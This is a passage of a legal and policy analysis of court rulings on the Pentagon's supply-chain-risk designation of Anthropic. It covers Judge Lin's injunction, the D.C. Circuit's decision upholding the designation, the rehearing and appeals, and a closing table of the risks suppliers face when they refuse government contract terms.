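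Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the public. Lin held that this freedom did not apply, because an order to private companies to stop trading with Anthropic goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost even if it had applied, since it had shown no need for such broad measures. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer would not say whether the First Amendment forbids ending a contract purely to silence criticism of the president.

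Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before imposing sanctions. A reply could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a company on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. That ruling required advance notice unless the government could show a particular need for haste.

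On the statute, Lin read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as words about secret attacks. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is doing something quite different. She also found procedural failures:

- Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered them.
- His letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures, as the statute requires.
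- The Department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it, although he was also negotiating the contract.
- Michael finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She also left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and to choose any AI supplier. In her view, ordinary procurement rules already gave officials the means to remove Claude.

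### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The same three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit dealt with the section 4713 designation from April onwards. On 8 April they refused to suspend it while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Department obtained AI during a war.

According to the law firm Jones Walker, the panel asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. Lin had found that Anthropic had no control after delivery, but Anthropic does shape a model before delivery by training it. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical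 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson was much more critical of Hegseth.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao, writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation. They found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude presented a risk covered by the statute. They relied partly on Claude's past refusals of government requests, and partly on a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. That dispute had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

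The majority rejected the complaint about notice because the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then let the company contest it. In an emergency, the statute allows the Department to exclude a company before giving it notice and a chance to respond.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. They agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but they saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department had given it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's essay in January, and acted only when he refused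 the contract term. The majority regarded Hegseth's insults as "pungent" rhetoric around what was basically a business dispute.

Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

### Why the courts disagreed

The courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a designation, the presidential order and the ban on contractors. The last two were the hardest to explain as an effort to protect military software. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the Department's own supply chain. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a plausible reason for that exclusion, but a poor reason to stop a contractor that makes boots from using Claude.

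Lin and the majority also described the same events differently. Lin treated the refusals at the CDC as a customer service problem that Anthropic had solved, whereas the majority saw refusals as evidence that Claude might fail. The majority described a dispute over a military operation, whereas Lin described a question that an Anthropic executive had asked another company. Anthropic took no action to stop the use.

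Lin's account of the facts is more detailed, and the government accepted much of it. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Fortune (2026), they also argued that the Department cannot properly evaluate such models because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", an argument that applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

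Each court had a good point about motive. The majority's timeline makes it unlikely that Anthropic's opinions alone led to the exclusion. But Michael expressly counted the company's public statements as part of the risk in his memorandum, so it is hard to believe they made no difference. The legal question is whether officials would have excluded Anthropic if it had refused quietly, and there is no direct evidence either way.

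The statutes differ enough that both rulings on their wording could be right. Section 4713 does not require an adversary, and "manipulate" is a broader word than "subvert". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to narrower threats. Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific ones before it. "Manipulate" would then mean something hostile or underhand, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function".

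If "manipulate" has its widest meaning, every developer that trains a model to refuse anything manipulates how it functions. OpenAI does so through refusal training and filters, with the Department's agreement. The agency head would still have to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work, but judges who defer heavily to such findings will rarely overturn one. The technology trade association CCIA called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned that contractors no longer know what might make them a risk.

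The majority's reading also has practical support, because a commander whose software fails in battle is in the same danger whatever the supplier intended, and Congress did write "any person". But the government already has ordinary ways to stop buying software it considers unreliable. Section 4713 also lets it keep a supplier out of other companies' work for the agency, which is a heavy penalty for an open disagreement about terms.

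### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling.

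By 20 November, the full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. A decision to rehear the case would not in itself let Claude back into the Department's systems, because the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

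The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's August decision provides for permanent relief to replace the March order, and the government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment. It is unclear whether the government has done so. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agreed with Lin on free speech or notice while the D.C. Circuit kept its present view, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute.

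For now, both rulings are in effect. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and military contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Department. The Department may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including when another company supplies Claude.

### What a supplier can safely refuse

A supplier that refuses all business with the government is safest, because the Department can buy elsewhere. Amodei's offer of an orderly handover would have put his company in roughly this position. The main remaining danger is an order under the Defense Production Act, which no court has tested against an AI developer.

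Selling while insisting on restrictions is much riskier. Under the September ruling, the Department may treat a supplier's refusal of a term the Department considers essential as part of a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling does not remove that danger, because only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under section 4713.

| What the company refuses | Main risk | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
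| To sell to the government at all | An order to supply under the Defense Production Act | Fairly safe, but untested |
| To drop its restrictions before signing a contract | Loss of the sale, and possible exclusion from the Department's supply chain | Weak at the Department; better at civilian agencies |
| To accept looser terms during a contract | Termination for convenience and possible exclusion | Weak, though the old terms apply until the contract ends |
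| To keep quiet about the dispute | Retaliation that is hard to prove | Both courts protect the speech itself |
| To keep supplying after a breach | Liability for default if it has misjudged the breach | Depends on a written right to suspend |
| To cut unrelated ties with a blacklisted supplier | Quiet loss of military contracts | Strong; the government conceded that it had no authority for the ban |

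The rulings give a supplier an odd incentive to speak publicly. A supplier that refuses only in private may have no retaliation claim, because it has made no public statements for the government to punish. Arguing its case in public as well at least gives it a claim, although the D.C. Circuit may find that the refusal, rather than the speech, caused the sanction. Speaking publicly also carries a risk, because Michael counted it as a reason for distrust.

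A supplier can reduce the risk by settling its limits early, keeping them out of the model's training where possible, and promising a long handover. It should also keep a written record of every offer, since a court may ask whether the Department had a milder option. Anthropic did much of this and was still excluded. A supplier that can't afford to lose its military customers and their contractors should therefore not count on the courts to protect it if it refuses to agree to "all lawful uses".
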